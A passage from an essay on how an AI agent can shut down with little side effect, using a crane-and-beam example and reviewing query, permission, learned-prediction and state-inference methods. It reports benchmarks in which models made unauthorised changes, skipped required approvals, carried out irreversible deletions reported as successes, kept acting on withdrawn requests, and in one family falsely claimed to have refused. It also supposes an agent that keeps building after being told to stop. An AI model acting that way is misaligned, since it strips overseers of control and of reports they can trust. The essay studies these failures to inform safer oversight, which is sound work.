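2. It locks those features in different combinations and plans again. Any further features that the new plans change join the set, and the agent repeats this until the set stops growing. Only these features are worth asking about.
3. For each possible question about k of these features, the agent looks for the worst case, in which a different question of the same size would have led to a much better plan. The difference in value is the question's maximum regret.
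4. It asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose the unknown features on the building site are the beam's position, the scaffolding and the building. With everything free, the best plan is H, which changes the beam and the scaffolding. With the scaffolding locked, the best plan is L. With the beam locked, the agent can only keep holding it up, which scores 0. Plan D never appears because L needs fewer permissions and scores higher, so the agent has no reason to ask about the building.

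If the agent can ask about only one feature, it should ask whether it may move the beam. A single "yes" leads it to plan L, which scores 0.970. Permission to damage the scaffolding would not make any new plan available on its own, because plan H also moves the beam. Asking about the scaffolding therefore has a maximum regret of 0.970. If no answer comes, the agent holds the beam up indefinitely and never switches off.

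Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of a 6-by-6 grid. A robot had to reach a switch in the far corner, and ten clean carpets lay in its way. There was no penalty for stepping on a carpet and a penalty of up to 1 point for stepping on other squares, but the robot didn't know whether its user minded dirty carpets. Before it moved, it could ask one question about k of the carpets. The method always found a question as good as the best one from an exhaustive search, and it took much less time than the search as k grew. A greedy shortcut often did as well for small k, but it fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four carpets and ten were relevant.

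Features can also be "revertible", which means the agent may change them if it restores them by the end. This permission suits a wind-down. An operator could let the agent close the site road while it lowers the beam, as long as it reopens the road before switching off.

The method assumes that the agent has a complete model of its surroundings, and the 2018 version works best when the agent already has one safe plan. In the cellars it has none, because every plan floods something. A 2020 sequel by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers this case. The agent asks about as few side effects as possible until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. If somebody answers that the cardboard may get wet, the agent saves the archive. If the owners forbid both floods, the agent can prove that no safe plan exists. But the water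 keeps rising, and the locks provide no way to rank one violation above another.

### Permissions written in advance

The operators could answer such questions before the agent starts work by listing the effects it is allowed to have. Nobody would then have to be available when the agent stops. A list of permitted effects is also safer than a list of forbidden ones when the agent gains new abilities, because any effect not on the list stays forbidden. Yudkowsky thinks a limited agent may need only a few entries. Once its operators have told it that a cancer cure is allowed to make people feel healthier and increase the population, it can keep its other effects as small as possible. The list should be even shorter after a stop request, because the agent no longer has to allow for the benefits of a cure.

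*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how to make such a list precise. Its benchmark contains 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and each task comes with the set of changes that the user has authorised. The researchers define collateral damage as

changes the agent made − changes the user authorised

where the minus sign means removing one set from the other. A program computes this from the record of the agent's actions, so no judge has to interpret what the agent wrote. If the request is ambiguous, the authorised set is empty and the agent has to ask.

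For the building site, the list might have a single entry, "a load in the air may be moved to the ground". Plan D makes a hundred changes that aren't on the list. Plan L makes none, and neither does plan H, because the agent has already switched off when the beam lands and so isn't changing anything. Discounting breaks the tie between L and H in favor of H, so the agent drops the beam.

The list could cover outcomes instead, so that damaged scaffolding counts no matter who causes it. But then the agent has a reason to keep the plumbers out, since their pipes aren't on the list. A better repair is to add a duty, "put down anything you have lifted before you switch off". This selects plan L and gives the agent no reason to keep the plumbers out, but whoever wrote it had to think of loads. A trench pump or a half-poured column would need another duty.

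There is some evidence that written rules of this kind work for software. Waghmare and Sufi applied their reversibility classes to recorded runs, 29 of which contained a harmful action that they could trace to an attack. Their rules would have held back the action in all 29, whereas a simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing would have held it back in 18. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of recovery in 36 software workflows, includes a recovery system that lacked such knowledge. With no registered inverse actions and no description of the domain, the system couldn't work out how to compensate for a completed step, so it retried a limited number of times.

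### Predicting what people would object to

Paul Christiano proposed that the agent learn to predict whether people would call a change problematic if asked, and avoid the change if it expected them to. Nobody would have to write a list, and the agent could be careful in proportion to its uncertainty.

He also argued that this can't do worse than an impact measure, if the agent learns sensibly. Suppose the agent can't learn the complicated concept of an important change but can learn the simpler concept of a big one. If 1 per cent of big changes are important, it can at least predict that each big change has a 1 per cent chance of being important.

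If every displaced object at the site counts as a big change, and an important change does 10 units of harm, then each displaced object adds 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 to the expected harm.

| Plan | Objects displaced | Expected harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, halt | 11 | 1.1 | −0.10 |
| L, lower the beam | 1 | 0.1 | 0.87 |
| D, dismantle | 101 | 10.1 | −9.97 |

An ordinary impact penalty would give these same scores with λ at 0.1, measured from the state at the request. Christiano's agent therefore uses the equivalent of an impact penalty when it knows only the size of a change, and it can improve on that by learning more. If it assumes a 1 per cent chance that people object to each new length of pipe, the plumbers' five lengths add 0.5 to the expected harm, so it locks the gate. If it learns that the chance is only one in ten thousand, the expected harm is 0.005, which is less than the 0.010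 it loses by spending a step on the gate, so it lets the plumbers in.

Yudkowsky first replied that reviewers' time is limited. If ten reviewers can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day without getting careless, they can do 440 checks in all. If a catastrophic action is 1,000th on the list of suspicious items, nobody will look at it. If each of a thousand big changes is given the same 1 per cent chance of being important, about ten will be important, and a day's checks would find four or five of them. So a prediction that is no worse than using size alone may still be far too weak. Stopping the agent makes the shortage of time worse, because an agent with a thousand jobs in progress may need a thousand decisions within minutes.

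His second objection was that the prediction may not generalise. A system trained on labelled examples might learn a peculiar version of "problematic" that fits every example but fails when the agent discovers new options, especially if the agent is searching for plans that score well. He would rather understand the core of low impact explicitly, if it has one. Christiano also worried about moving from a weak agent with crude plans to a smarter one whose plans may have been optimised to look harmless. But he thought machine learning had a better track record than hand-written definitions, and he doubted that low impact had a clean definition.

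A recent experiment bears on how much people would have to teach. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 human comparisons of plans for cleaning up after an AI agent had done harm on a computer. People tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones, which on the building site favours L over D.

Li and colleagues then used the comparisons to train a small language model to score plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed ten plans for each problem, and the small model picked one. Human judges compared the results on 50 tasks, and the researchers estimate from their choices that people would prefer this system to unaided Sonnet 67 per cent of the time. The figure was 61 per cent when a larger model chose plans using a written list of criteria. The advantage was clearest when the agent had only 15 steps, as it might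 in a wind-down. About a thousand judgements were therefore enough to teach the small model something useful, although the agent didn't have to notice the harm for itself.

Two judges independently rated 130 of the pairs, and their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in what people value. If they are right, predicting "what people would say" requires specifying which people. The crew may want the beam down quickly, while a tenant may care more about the noise.

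### What the site already shows

The agent can also learn what people value without asking anyone, from the state in which they have left their surroundings. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is spotless, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this into an algorithm. A person, Alice, has been acting in a room before the robot arrives. The robot sees only the final state, s₀. For each candidate set of preferences θ, it considers everything Alice might have done and adds up the probabilities of the histories that end in s₀:

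P(s₀ | θ) = Σ over possible histories of P(history ending in s₀ | θ)

It then starts from a mild assumption about which preferences are plausible and looks for the θ that makes s₀ most likely. It adds the resulting reward to the one its designer specified.

Intact scaffolding is evidence that the crew cares about it. Suppose an indifferent crew would damage it on 10 per cent of days, and a crew that cared would damage it on 1 per cent. The chance that it is still undamaged after 20 days is 0.12 with the indifferent crew and 0.82 with the caring one. An agent that began with even odds and finds the scaffolding intact should then be 87 per cent sure that the crew cares.

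Shah and colleagues compared their method with two penalties in simple grid worlds.

| Test | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Moving toy train | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Apples to harvest, no stated task | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Toy train needs a battery, not in the task | Fail | Fail | Pass |
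| Vase far from Alice's route | Pass | Pass | Fail |

In the toy train test, the first penalty made the robot break the train immediately so that the train would stay where it was. In the last test, Alice's route never went near the vase, so the robot couldn't infer anything about her preferences from the vase being intact, and it broke the vase. The method passed this test too when the robot didn't know where Alice had started, because in some of the histories it then considered, she had gone past the vase.

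The inferred reward helps with shutdown because it applies to states. Wrecked scaffolding is bad even if it would have been wrecked by default, so plan H gets a low score if the agent counts what happens after it switches off. But the agent has to infer the reward from the right state. At the stop request, the beam is in the air because the agent lifted it. If the agent assumed people had put it there, it would conclude that they like beams in the air. Using the state before activation avoids that mistake, but the building wasn't there then, which may count in favour of plan D.

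The successes with the apples and the battery also show a risk, because the robot inferred a task that nobody had given it and carried it out. An agent that sees a half-finished building could likewise infer that people want it finished, and keep building after they have told it to stop. Shah and colleagues suggest separating the task from the things that should stay as they are, but leave the method to future work. Their algorithm also relied on hand-coded features and a known model of the environment. They also note that people need some things that nobody arranged, such as the oxygen in the air.

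### How good is a language model's judgement?

Language models have been trained on a lot of text about archives and scaffolding, so they may already have the knowledge these methods are meant to supply. Recent tests suggest that they often have it but don't use it reliably.

*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,939 actions on 193 websites, which trained annotators labelled as safe, low-risk or high-risk. High-risk actions have significant or irreversible consequences, such as deleting an account or sending an email. The models tested are now old. Leading ones at the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, recognised fewer than 60 per cent of the high-risk actions. Training on the labels raised one small open model's recognition rate from 20 to 76 per cent, so it would still have let through about one high-risk action in four.

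Newer models also do things the user hasn't permitted. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 11 models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of 2,211 runs, with rates ranging from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The rate was by far the highest for ambiguous requests, at 38.8 per cent, even though the instructions told every model to ask instead of guessing. Training doesn't always fix this. None of the versions trained for *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) learned to ask which of several contacts the user meant. A model that guesses when a request about email is ambiguous might also guess which cellar to pump.

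*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes models that carried out deletions, bank transfers and public broadcasts without asking for confirmation. Gemini 3 Flash completed an irreversible mass deletion and reported it as a success. In some other cases the models seemed to hold back, but only because the simulated environment had blocked them.

A single good result proves little. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models 2,128 times on simulated business tasks. One task required the agent to wait for a committee's approval before making a change. Every model family made the change without approval in at least some runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 5 of 32. In the main tests, no model did damage in every run of any task. If an agent mishandles a stop at the same rate, about 16 per cent, it has a 17 per cent chance of getting through ten rehearsals without a mistake.

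Khurdi also separates damage that the software can't undo, such as a deletion, from skipped approvals. Restoring the old value in a database doesn't supply the missing approval. One model family made the change while reporting that it had refused, so operators who relied on its report would have thought it hadn't made the change.

Part of the trouble may be that models fail to act on what they know. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied models in text-based grid worlds and found that information about the situation and the value of actions was often more reliable inside the model than in its behaviour. Interruptions are another weak point. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six strong models on website tasks in which users added to, revised or withdrew a request while the agent was working. Even capable agents often kept acting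 on outdated assumptions.

### When the agent's judgement is the reason for stopping

Sometimes the operators stop the agent because they no longer trust its estimate of what people want. In that case, its learned values may be faulty, particularly if U_S and U_N came from the same feedback. Plans L and D both let the agent keep acting on those values, and the other methods also leave some judgments to the agent.

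| Method | What the agent still judges | How to reduce the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of effects | Which effects will follow, and how large they are | Have a separate system predict them |
| One chosen question | Which plans exist and what each would change | Let operators ask about other plans |
| Written permissions | Whether an action fits the list | Have a separate program check each action |
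| Learned predictions | What people would object to | Keep the predictor outside the agent and train it on other data |
| Inference from the site | What people did there, and why | Infer before activation and have people check the result |

Written permissions depend least on the agent, as long as a separate program enforces them. A permission such as "Lower the load to the marked ground within three steps, then cut the power" leaves the agent very little room to misbehave. Li and colleagues' scoring model is also separate from the agent, but it can only choose among the plans the agent proposes.

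Even three steps may be too many. Suppose dropping the beam does 10 units of harm and a hostile agent could do 1,000 with three more crane movements. Plan L is then better than plan H only if the chance of hostility is below 1 per cent. The operators should estimate that chance, because they know why they are stopping the agent. They could convey their estimate by choosing between two buttons, one for an immediate halt and one for a wind-down.

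They may be able to avoid the choice by changing the equipment. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers reshaping an agent's environment as an alternative to having the agent learn from feedback. On the site, a brake could hold the beam after a halt, and a simple controller could then lower it without the agent. Somebody has to install both before the first lift.
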